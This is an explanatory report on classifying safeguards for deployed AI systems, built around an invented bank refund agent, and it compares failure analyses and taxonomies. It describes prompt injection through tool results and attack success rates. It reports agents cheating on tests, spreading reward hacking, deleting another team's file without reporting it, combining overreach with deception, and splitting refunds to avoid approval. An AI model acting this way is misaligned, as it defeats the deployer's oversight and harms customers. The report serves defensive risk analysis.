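# Safeguards for deployed AI systems: how to classify them and map them to risk controls

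## What a safeguard is and where it can sit in an AI system

Safeguards for deployed AI systems are measures that make harm from a system less likely or less severe once people are using it. Some are technical, such as a filter that blocks abusive messages or a limit on what the system can spend. Others are organisational, such as a rule that a manager must sign off each release or a duty to report incidents to a regulator. Organisations and people who deploy AI systems have to choose among these measures, and buyers, auditors and regulators have to judge their choices.

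According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on EU AI law, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when combined with other parts, such as a user interface. Many safeguards sit in those other parts.

### The basic terms

People who write about AI risk use "mitigation", "guardrail", "control" and "safeguard" almost interchangeably. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and found that people used even a common term like "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) to mean different actions. Its definition of a mitigation, "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", works equally well for a safeguard.

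Auditors and regulated industries use "control" more strictly than "safeguard", for a measure that reduces a named risk and that someone can check. Asking staff to watch refunds is a weak safeguard. Requiring a supervisor to review 50 randomly chosen refunds every day and sign a log is a control against wrong payments, because an auditor can check the log.

A failure mode is a specific way that the system, or people's use of it, can go wrong. Failure modes range from incorrect output to a fault that spreads from one system to another.

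The rest of this discussion uses an invented example, a bank that lets an AI agent handle refund claims. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and acts through tools such as payment or email systems. The bank's agent holds 20,000 conversations a day and makes 2,000 refunds averaging €40, for a total of €80,000 a day. A human must approve any refund above €200. To accept or refuse a claim, the agent calls a scoring rule, a short formula that adds or subtracts points for facts such as the age of the account and the number of earlier claims. The bank (the deployer) buys access to the model from the company that developed it (the developer), and built everything else itself.

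Now suppose that one refund in a hundred is a mistake. That makes 20 mistakes a day, worth €800. If a check catches 15 of them, five remain, worth €200 a day or about €73,000 a year. This remaining loss is the residual risk, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The bank's managers have to decide whether to accept it, and the accuracy of the €73,000 figure depends on the estimate that the check catches three mistakes in four.

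Safeguards also differ in what carries them out. A runtime safeguard, such as a filter or a spending limit, acts while the system is working. An organisational safeguard, such as a release review or an incident report, depends on people following a rule. One reason to distinguish them is that they act at different speeds. The bank agent makes a refund every 43 seconds on average, so a fault that begins just after a monthly review could affect about 60,000 refunds before the next one. However, a review might reveal that the refund policy is unfair, which a spending limit cannot do.

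Many safeguards combine software, people and rules. For example, when a refund exceeds €200, a bank's software holds the payment and an employee follows a rule to decide whether to release it. If the employee approves every refund without looking, the safeguard doesn't protect the bank, even though the software works correctly.

Runtime safeguards also require work before launch. The bank can monitor refunds in June only if someone decided before launch what the log would record. RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* maps 15 families of controls to the design, development, deployment and operation phases. Runtime monitoring appears only in deployment and operation, but 11 of the 15 families, including logging, appear in every phase.

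### Before, during and after a failure

Auditors commonly sort controls by when they act. A preventive control acts before a failure, as when the bank's payment system rejects any refund above €200 that lacks an approval. A detective control reveals a failure. For example, a program could compare refunds with the original purchases every night and list the cases in which the bank paid back more than the customer had spent. A corrective control limits or repairs the effects, such as by recovering those overpayments.

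Detection alone does not repair a failure. If nobody reads the nightly list, the bank's losses stay the same. The labels also depend on which failure one is considering, since a list that exposes last night's overpayments may lead to a fix that prevents tomorrow's.

Lawmakers use terms such as "preventive" more loosely than auditors do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's main AI legislation, bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Its preamble lists refusal training, output controls and abuse detection as "preventive measures" that a provider could take against such output, with corrective measures due once someone has circumvented them. An auditor would class abuse detection as a detective control. Anyone comparing a legal text with an audit checklist should therefore match measures by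 what they do rather than by their headings.

### The path of a request

A safeguard can sit in any of the four components of an agent, which Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists as the model, a harness, tools and an environment. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions and uses tools. Anthropic argues that good training is not enough, because an attacker can still exploit a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, since it moves part of the burden to customers. It is still correct, because training a model cannot set some safeguards, such as the spending limit in a bank's payment system.

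Dividing the system into four components is too coarse for deciding who does what, so this example follows one claim through seven components. A customer of the bank writes that a shop charged their card twice for €35.

The message comes in through a user account. The bank can require a login, cap the number of claims each customer can file, and close the accounts of customers who abuse the service. These safeguards all belong to the deployer. The developer has no relationship with the bank's customers, though it can suspend the bank's access to the model.

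Next, the message passes through an input check, software that examines text before the model receives it. The check might remove card numbers or block wording typical of a known attack. The developer may run classifiers (models trained to recognise, for example, attacks) on everything that reaches its service, and the bank, as the deployer, can add another check before the message reaches them.

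The model then receives the message along with its instructions, the standing text in which the bank describes the agent's job and the refund policy. Only the developer controls the original training. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes how some developers use that training to build in an order of precedence for cases where the deployer's instructions conflict with text from outsiders. The bank chooses the model and writes the instructions, but it can do little else at this point unless the developer offers further training as a service. Instructions are also an unreliable way to enforce a hard limit. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "never pay more than €200 without approval", but a payment system that enforces the same limit will reject every unapproved payment above it, barring a bug.

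An output check examines what the model produces, such as a reply or a payment request, before it takes effect. The developer and the bank can both run such checks, but they know different things. A developer's filter may catch threats or instructions for making weapons, but it has no access to the bank's refund terms, so only the bank can test replies against them. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an airline whose chatbot promised a customer something that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The airline had to pay the customer $812.02. Nothing in the chatbot's reply would have triggered a general content filter.

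If the claim looks sound, the agent uses its tools to look up the card record, call the scoring rule and send a payment order. Each step requires credentials, such as keys or passwords, for the system involved. The deployer has the most control here and the developer very little. The bank can make the card records read-only, allow refunds only to the card that made the purchase, and build the €200 threshold into the payment system itself. These limits restrict the damage a failure can do. The Frontier Model Forum compares two agents that fall for the same prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent processes. The damage is small if the agent is isolated and has narrow permissions, but could extend to stolen data or unauthorised changes if it has broad access to files and stored credentials.

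Tools also make the path a loop, because their results go back to the model, which then takes another step. For example, a tool might return a card transaction with hidden instructions in the merchant's note. That note reaches the model without passing the check on customer messages, so the bank also needs a check on tool results.

All of this runs on computing infrastructure: servers, networks and storage. The developer, or a cloud company, secures the machines that run the model. The bank secures the machines that run everything else, and can restrict which outside addresses the agent can reach. This split of responsibility depends on what the deployer buys. In CoSAI's scheme, the customer is responsible for the least with a ready-made application, more with a platform for building its own, and the most with bare rented servers. A bank that ran a freely downloadable model on rented servers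 would be responsible for nearly everything above the hardware.

The staff come last. They approve the larger refunds, answer complaints and respond to alarms. They work for the deployer, which trains them and sets their rules. The developer can help by documenting what the model does badly.

The party able to act at a given point in an AI system may differ from the party accountable for it. CoSAI recommends exactly one accountable party for each component, even where another party does the work. Its tables match the seven parts fairly well.

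| Part of the system | Component in CoSAI's tables | Who answers for it | Who else does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Identity and access management | End user or organisation | Cloud or platform provider |
| Input and output checks | Content filtering and moderation | Model provider | End user or organisation |
| Model | Model safety and security systems | Model provider | Others only support |
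| Tools and credentials | Plugins and data connections | Application developer | End user or organisation |
| Computing infrastructure | AI compute infrastructure | Cloud or platform provider | Others only support |
| Staff | User training and accountability | End user or organisation | Application developer |

The bank built its own application, so it is both "application developer" and "organisation", and it is responsible for accounts, tools and staff. The table's row on filtering seems hard to reconcile with a case CoSAI also works through, in which a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. In that case, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack, the platform provider for keeping customers' processes separate, the application developer for guardrails and input validation, and the deploying organisation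 for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Presumably the table refers to filters that come with the model, and the case to filters that the application adds. A bank that relies on its developer's filter would benefit from a contract that states who maintains the filter.

"Developer and deployer" is a simplification. CoSAI distinguishes eight roles, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a matrix that divides 247 control objectives among five roles. These are industry proposals for who should be responsible for what, and they aren't binding unless they are written into a contract.

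### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, the law imposes some duties regardless of the contract. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides AI systems into four tiers of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and the sorting of CVs, face requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. A transparency tier covers AI-generated content and chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Other systems, about 85% by an early estimate, carry no obligations, and general-purpose models have separate rules. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable, so in December 2026 only part of this applies. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps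 starts applying* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Transparency duties and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers of older generative systems had until 2 December to start marking their output, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the amendment deferred no other transparency duty. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly. Judging by the Commission's examples, the bank agent belongs in the transparency tier, so the bank's customers must already be told that they are talking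 to a machine. If the bank also used an AI system to score loan applications, that use would probably count as high-risk.

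## Listing the ways the system can fail

Each safeguard is chosen to address a particular failure, so a deployer should start by listing the possible failures. A workable list has eight: wrong output, deliberate misuse, manipulation by planted instructions, actions beyond the system's authority, worse performance after a change, unfair or unexplained decisions, excessive trust by people, and failures that spread between systems. These categories overlap, and many incidents involve more than one.

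The right safeguard for a failure mode depends largely on four properties: whether anyone can see the failure before it does harm, how fast the harm follows, whether anyone can undo it, and who can act. Detection, for example, helps little when the damage is permanent. If only the developer can repair a fault, the deployer has to limit the damage elsewhere in the system.

### The eight failure modes

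Wrong output is a false statement, a miscalculation or a mistaken action that nobody intended. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents and found hallucination, a false claim that the system presents as fact, in 56 of them. In several, someone had submitted the false material to a court. A bank can catch many such errors in time by comparing a reply with the refund policy, or a payment with the card record. It can usually correct the rest afterwards, unless the customer has already relied on the answer.

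For the court cases, Li and colleagues also recorded a failure by the user, who had not checked the output. They found 23 incidents of this kind of over-trust in work that needs a licence or has professional standards. Over-trust is hard to spot from outside. If a bank employee approves every refund above €200, either the agent makes no mistakes or the employee has stopped checking, and the approval log is the same in both cases.

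In deliberate misuse, the system may work correctly for a user who wants to do harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with AI's help. The bank agent is more likely to encounter customers who invent claims. A single false claim for €40 looks honest, but the bank can detect a suspicious pattern, such as forty claims from linked accounts, because it can see its accounts and the developer can't.

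Manipulation by planted instructions is called prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a contest in which people attacked 24 models with methods including prompt injection. The success rate per attempt ran from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts are independent, about 230 of them at the 0.3% rate give an even chance of at least one success. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. A successful attack can cause harm within seconds, and the bank might recover a fraudulent refund but not a customer's data.

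An agent exceeds its authority when it does something that nobody permitted, whether or not an attacker is involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* lists a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Whether anyone can undo such an act depends on what the agent had access to. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents from public posts and uses a language model to sort them. It classes 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. People probably don't post about most small mishaps, so the true share of severe cases may be lower.

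Logs at least seem to preserve the evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased its traces, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, although it could not have restored a deleted database.

Decline after a change is the failure mode with the least evidence. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a model upgrade changes an agent's behaviour immediately while its monitors remain tuned to the old model. They present this as a hazard to look for and document no cases. Gray Swan's results suggest that the change could be large, since two models from the same family, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of test runs. A bank that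 switched from one to the other without testing could get a noticeably different agent. This failure is among the easiest to anticipate if someone tells the bank about the change.

Unfair decisions are rarely visible in a single case. Suppose the bank's scoring rule deducts points for new accounts. Recent immigrants would have more valid claims refused than other customers, yet each refusal would follow the rule, and a customer who gets no explanation would have little basis for an appeal. Only a comparison between groups would reveal the pattern, perhaps months later. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists 219 incidents under "Discrimination and Toxicity", but that category also includes offensive content, so the count doesn't show how many involved unfair decisions.

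A fault can also spread between systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Some agents cheated to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting cheats did not stop the spread, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. If that holds outside the laboratory, a deployer has to remove cheats from shared records as well as reject them.

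The table below gives rough judgements of the four properties for the bank agent. A hospital or an airline would fill it in differently for its own system.

| Failure mode | Visible before harm? | How fast is the harm? | Can anyone undo it? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Often, by checking records and policy | Seconds to days | Usually | Bank; developer for the model |
| Deliberate misuse | Sometimes, from account patterns | Minutes | Partly | Mainly the bank |
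| Planted instructions | Sometimes | Seconds | Money perhaps, leaked data no | Bank for permissions, developer for resistance |
| Exceeding authority | Yes, if each action passes a check | Seconds | Depends on the tool | Bank |
| Decline after a change | Yes, by testing before the switch | At once, in every conversation | Mostly, by going back and redoing cases | Whoever makes the change |
| Unfair or unexplained decisions | Only across many cases | Weeks or months | Partly; some customers will have given up | Bank, which wrote the scoring rule |
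| Over-trust by people | Rarely | Builds slowly, then as fast as the error it lets through | As far as that error allows | Bank's managers |
| Spread between systems | Yes, if someone watches what agents share | Minutes | With difficulty | Whoever runs the shared channel |

Planted instructions and overreach call for runtime safeguards, because no employee can react in seconds. Unfairness and over-trust call for people to review many cases over a long period.

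### What incident studies say about causes

Most reported harm involves the way people use AI. Li and colleagues found failures of use in 301 of their 499 incidents, failures of development and evaluation in 118, failures of design in 112 and failures of release in 9, with some incidents counted in more than one category. Malicious use accounted for 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system and so had no chance to protect themselves.

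The AI Incident Database, which also covers older kinds of AI, is more evenly split, with 283 incidents of misuse and 261 of system failure and limitation. Software assigned those labels. Both counts depend on what people choose to report. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be over-represented and faults that companies find in their own testing to be under-represented. A harm that builds up slowly may never be recorded as an incident. A bank that set its priorities by these counts would put too much weight on deepfakes relative to its scoring rule.

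The counts are more useful for checking that a list has no gaps. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents into three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harms). Harm by design has no obvious place among the eight failure modes, because the system does what its owner intended. A deployer's own safeguards are unlikely to help with such harm, so outsiders have to step in.

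CSET also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. The bank's scoring rule, for example, is a simple component that can do harm. But the finding describes past incidents and may not hold for agents. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

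### How often agents cheat

Cheating matters here because an agent that cheats often exceeds its authority and may report work it hasn't done. If a bank judged its agent by the number of claims closed, the agent could close claims without reading them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test had 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

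OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences among the lowest rates may be due to chance, but the difference between the lowest and highest rates is not. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

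Other tests give very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to, which is further reason not to rely on written instructions for a hard limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own figures as lower bounds because the detection software misses some cheating.

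It would be a mistake to multiply any of these rates by the bank's 2,000 daily refunds, because the rate depends on the task, the available shortcuts and the definition of cheating. Gray Swan's ranking can help the bank shortlist models, but to estimate how often they would cheat, the bank would have to test them on its own claims with its own tools.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

General lists of failures leave out those specific to one system. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for finding them. In the three steps Li and colleagues describe, the team lists the functions of the system or the steps of the process, works out how each can go wrong, and then identifies the effect and cause of each failure.

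The bank agent reads a claim, looks up the card record, calls the scoring rule, sends a payment order and replies to the customer. When it looks up the record, it could open the wrong person's, perhaps because it searches by name and two customers have the same name. Its reply would then reveal a stranger's purchases. When it sends the payment order, it could refund the list price to a customer who paid a discounted price.

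Teams then usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to detect, and a 10 means the team would almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the three scores to get the failure's risk priority number, and starts with the failure that has the highest number.

Suppose the bank's team gives the privacy breach a severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 5, and gives the wrong amount 3, 6 and 5. Both multiply to 90 (9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 6 × 5), so the method ranks exposing a customer's private purchases and overpaying a few euros equally.

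The arithmetic is flawed because the scores are ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times worse, as multiplication assumes. The product is also sensitive to small changes in a score. If someone successfully argues for lowering the breach's occurrence score from 2 to 1, its product halves to 45 and drops well below that of the overpayment. The usual remedy is to deal with every failure of very high severity first, whatever its product.

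A check should lower the detection score only if it catches the failure before the harm. If the bank introduces a nightly check of the logs and the team lowers both detection scores from 5 to 2, both products fall to 36. The bank can reclaim an overpayment the next morning, but it cannot undo a disclosure to a stranger.

FMEA is still a good way to make a team go through every step of a process. Its deeper limitation is that it examines parts one at a time, while some accidents happen even though every part works. Carlucci and colleagues set it aside for this reason.

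### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst asks who or what controls each process, and how an instruction could be unsafe even if every component works. Carlucci and colleagues set out four steps: define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each. The analyst also turns the hazards and unsafe actions into constraints, which state what the system must or must not do.

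For example, a customer of the bank might claim back €260 for a cancelled hotel booking. The losses to avoid are the bank paying money it doesn't owe and the customer never getting money they are due.

The control structure can be drawn as a column of four boxes. The manager at the top sets the refund policy and can suspend the agent. The employee in the second box approves or rejects large refunds. The agent in the third box sends payment orders to the payment system at the bottom, which pays, holds or rejects them. Arrows pointing down show these actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. The agent receives confirmation from the payment system, the employee receives the agent's summary of the case, and the manager receives the daily totals.

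Analysts using STPA then check each action for four ways it can be unsafe: leaving it out, taking it at all, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

| How the action is unsafe | What happens to the €260 refund | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | The agent sends no payment order although the claim is valid | A claim without a decision after two days must go to an employee |
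| Taken | The agent sends two orders of €130, and neither needs approval | The payment system must add up all refunds on a purchase before it applies the €200 threshold |
| Wrong time or order | The employee approves the refund before the card record has loaded, having seen only the agent's summary | The approval button must stay locked until the record is on screen |
| Continued too long | The confirmation is late, so the agent keeps sending the order and the customer gets €520 | The payment system must pay each claim number only once |

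FMEA could easily miss a failure like the split refund. The payment system correctly lets through two orders below €200, so neither reaches the employee for approval. The analyst looking for causes might find that the agent had learned that small orders go through faster.

Carlucci and colleagues write up to three constraints for each hazard: the system must not enter the dangerous state, it must detect and leave that state if it does, and it must repair the damage if losses follow. For the split refund, the bank would apply the threshold to the total, make a nightly list of purchases with two refunds, and recover what it overpaid. These are preventive, detective and corrective controls, respectively.

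The paper's own example is a company that develops advanced AI and lets a coding agent change its internal software. The paper reconstructs a typical company from public documents and defines six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe action it identifies is a shutdown order from the safety team that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. This could happen without anything breaking, because approval is slow or the warning sits in a queue. OpenAI, one of the paper's sources, reported a 30-minute delay before review of its internal agents' work. In that time the bank agent makes about 42 refunds, worth about €1,700 in total. The paper requires oversight to be faster than the agent; otherwise, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

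STPA produces a lot of material. With help from a language model, Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 possible causes, which they condensed to around 30. They acknowledge that other analysts would have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. They also declined to rank the results, because ranking requires data on how often failures happen and how much damage they do, which AI companies don't publish. A bank that analyses its own agent has much of that data in its refund logs and complaint files.

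## Choosing a scheme to classify safeguards

A long list of failures leads to a long list of safeguards, which an organisation has to sort to find gaps, divide up the work and compare its choices with those of others. Four existing schemes sort safeguards in different ways: by type of activity, by how organisations responded to past incidents, by how ready the technology is, and by how reliably a measure deals with a hazard.

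To compare them, suppose the bank has six safeguards for its refund agent:

- The payment system sends refunds only to the card that made the purchase.
- Software checks each reply against the refund policy before the customer sees it.
- An automatic stop halts all refunds if the total in one hour passes a preset amount.
- A program lists, every night, the refunds that exceeded the purchase price.
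- The bank tells customers that they are talking to a machine and gives a reason for each refusal.
- A manager must sign off any new version of the model before it goes live.

### Sorting by type of activity

Saeri and colleagues, a group centred on MIT, built the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy from the 831 measures they had collected. They began with four documents and tried grouping the measures in several ways, such as by who acts and by which risk each measure addresses. The grouping that fitted the most measures combined the stage of the system's life with whether the measure targets the technology or human behaviour. They then tested this grouping on new documents and revised it, completing three rounds in all. People extracted the measures from the documents, because language models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them.

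The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
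| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

These shares don't mean that technical measures matter least. Two documents, one from NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so the totals depend heavily on how finely those two split their advice. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears is weak evidence of its importance or of how many organisations have adopted it. The documents also concentrate on the most capable general-purpose systems and cover organisations that buy AI, such as the bank, in less detail.

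The exercise also exposed some confusion over terms. All 13 documents discuss "risk management", but some emphasise rules and culture while others emphasise monitoring after launch. In an earlier survey of AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. There is little consensus on red teaming, even on who should do it. If the bank's contract only requires the developer to "conduct red teaming", the developer might meet the requirement by having staff type offensive prompts for an afternoon. The contract should state who attacks what, for how long, and who sees the results.

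Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether any of the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another, which is the biggest gap for someone choosing safeguards. Only seven of the 13 documents, including the Unified Control Framework, explicitly link their measures to risks.

### Sorting by response to past incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what organisations reportedly did after something went wrong, whereas the MIT taxonomy describes what they could do. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract the actions each article reported. The model found no action in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error excluded nine more, which left 6,893 to classify. The model also drafted groupings of the actions. The researchers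 compared these by hand with the MIT subcategories and created new ones for whatever didn't fit.

Their AI Risk Response Taxonomy keeps all 23 MIT subcategories and adds nine. Two of the nine join existing categories: investigating a specific incident, and training or supporting people. The other seven form four new categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature;
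- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as a lawsuit or a fine;
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or removal from an app store;
- avoidance and denial.

Popchanovska and colleagues include denial in their taxonomy, although it is not a safeguard, because it happens and because it delays the information that regulators and courts need to force a correction. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused the customer's refund. It then argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal rejected. Under the taxonomy's rules, a legal defence of this kind counts as part of the litigation, so the figures for denial exclude it.

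Across the three collections, 77% to 81% of the classified entries contain at least one of the nine added subcategories. These figures overstate how much the MIT taxonomy missed, because incident investigation, the most common label, overlaps with MIT's subcategories for testing and incident response. The four new categories appear in 53% to 62% of entries. Denial appears in 3% to 4%, which is probably too low because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

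Relying on news articles also skews the other figures. Journalists can see lawsuits, fines and public apologies, but companies seldom publish how they retrained a model or changed their monitoring, so the taxonomy probably overstates legal responses and understates technical ones. An article may also report a promise in the same words as a completed action, and the labels don't distinguish between them. Some labels are odd, such as one entry that counts as denial because an executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you."

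To check the labelling, two people independently labelled 300 entries. They agreed on 66% of all the labels that either of them used. The model's overlap with each person was higher, at 76% and 81%. But the people and the model saw only the names of the subcategories, without the definitions, so the check shows that they read the names in similar ways but not that the labels are right.

### Sorting by readiness and adversary

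A deployer also needs to know whether a safeguard is available and whom it would stop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models while they run. Six monitor the system by producing evidence about what it is doing, seven verify that such evidence is trustworthy, and seven enforce limits on what the system can do. The ratings draw on academic papers and vendor documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

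Ansari rated 15 mechanisms as currently deployable, including output filtering and rate limits. Two were near-term (roughly two to three years away), one of which runs the model inside sealed hardware that can prove which code it executed. Two more, including mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, needed perhaps five to ten years of research. The last, monitoring each request's energy use as a governance tool, was speculative.

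A safeguard counts as "deployable" if a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. The label does not measure how well the complete safeguard would hold up. Reports on a model's capabilities count as deployable, for example, although no vendor cryptographically signs the results, so the reader has to trust whoever wrote them.

Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains the model to change its behaviour. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a hostile deployer with a state's resources, and only three offered partial protection. Such a deployer can run a model on its own machines, out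 of reach of a vendor's logs and filters. Retraining can also remove restraints built into the model, though a separate filter or an account suspension may still work.

All of this rests mostly on one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all counted equally. With seven items, one more disagreement could have changed either figure a lot. Both disputed mechanisms are among the 15 that Ansari calls deployable, so that total might be slightly too high.

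### Ranking by reliability

Machine designers have long ranked safeguards by preference. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, gives them three steps. They first try to design the hazard out. They then protect people from any hazard that remains, for instance with a guard around a blade. They rely on warnings and instructions only after that. The reason, according to an earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), is that features inherent in a machine are likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions.

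ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, uses the same order, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) legally requires manufacturers to follow it. The regulation groups alarms with protective measures, and training with warnings. According to the safety company IBF Solutions, machinery law does not allow a manufacturer to leave a hazard to the operating instructions if an economically feasible design change would remove it. Intertek (2025) notes that the EU's new Machinery Regulation keeps the three steps and applies from 20 January 2027.

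The hierarchy is only an analogy for the bank, because the 2003 edition expressly excludes damage to property and a mistaken refund injures nobody. Its reasoning still applies, but it is less clear what counts as safe design in an AI system. A payment tool with no field for a second account number is a better example than training a model to resist manipulation, because no message can make the agent fill in a field that doesn't exist. Training changes the model itself, but it is closer to a guard that usually works. It lacks the reliability that justifies ranking safe design first, since even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest was sometimes manipulated.

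### The six safeguards under the four schemes

The MIT placements below rely on the examples that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* gives for each subcategory. Several placements are debatable.

| Safeguard | Saeri and colleagues | Popchanovska and colleagues | Ansari | Three-step hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds only to the original card | Technical: model safety engineering | Restrictive action, if the bank added it after an incident | Enforcement: action permissions | Safe design |
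| Check of replies against policy | Technical: model safety engineering or content safety | As under MIT, if added after an incident | Enforcement: output filtering | Protective measure |
| Automatic stop | Operational: incident response; or governance: safety decision frameworks | Restrictive action for the halt, incident response for the restart | Enforcement: off-switch (loose fit) | Protective measure |
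| Nightly list of overpayments | Operational: monitoring | Monitoring; investigation once someone looks into a case | No clear place | Protective measure at best |
| Notice and reasons for refusal | Transparency: user rights and recourse | As under MIT, if added after an incident | No clear place | Information |
| Sign-off on a new model | Operational: staged deployment; or governance: board oversight | As under MIT, if added after an incident | No clear place | No clear place |

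The MIT taxonomy is the best of the four for finding gaps. If the bank went through all 23 subcategories, it would notice that it has no channel for whistleblowers and no rule on how long to keep customers' data. It is much less useful for judging how strong a safeguard is. The card restriction and the reply check can both go under model safety engineering, although the first blocks every payment to another card and the second will miss some bad replies.

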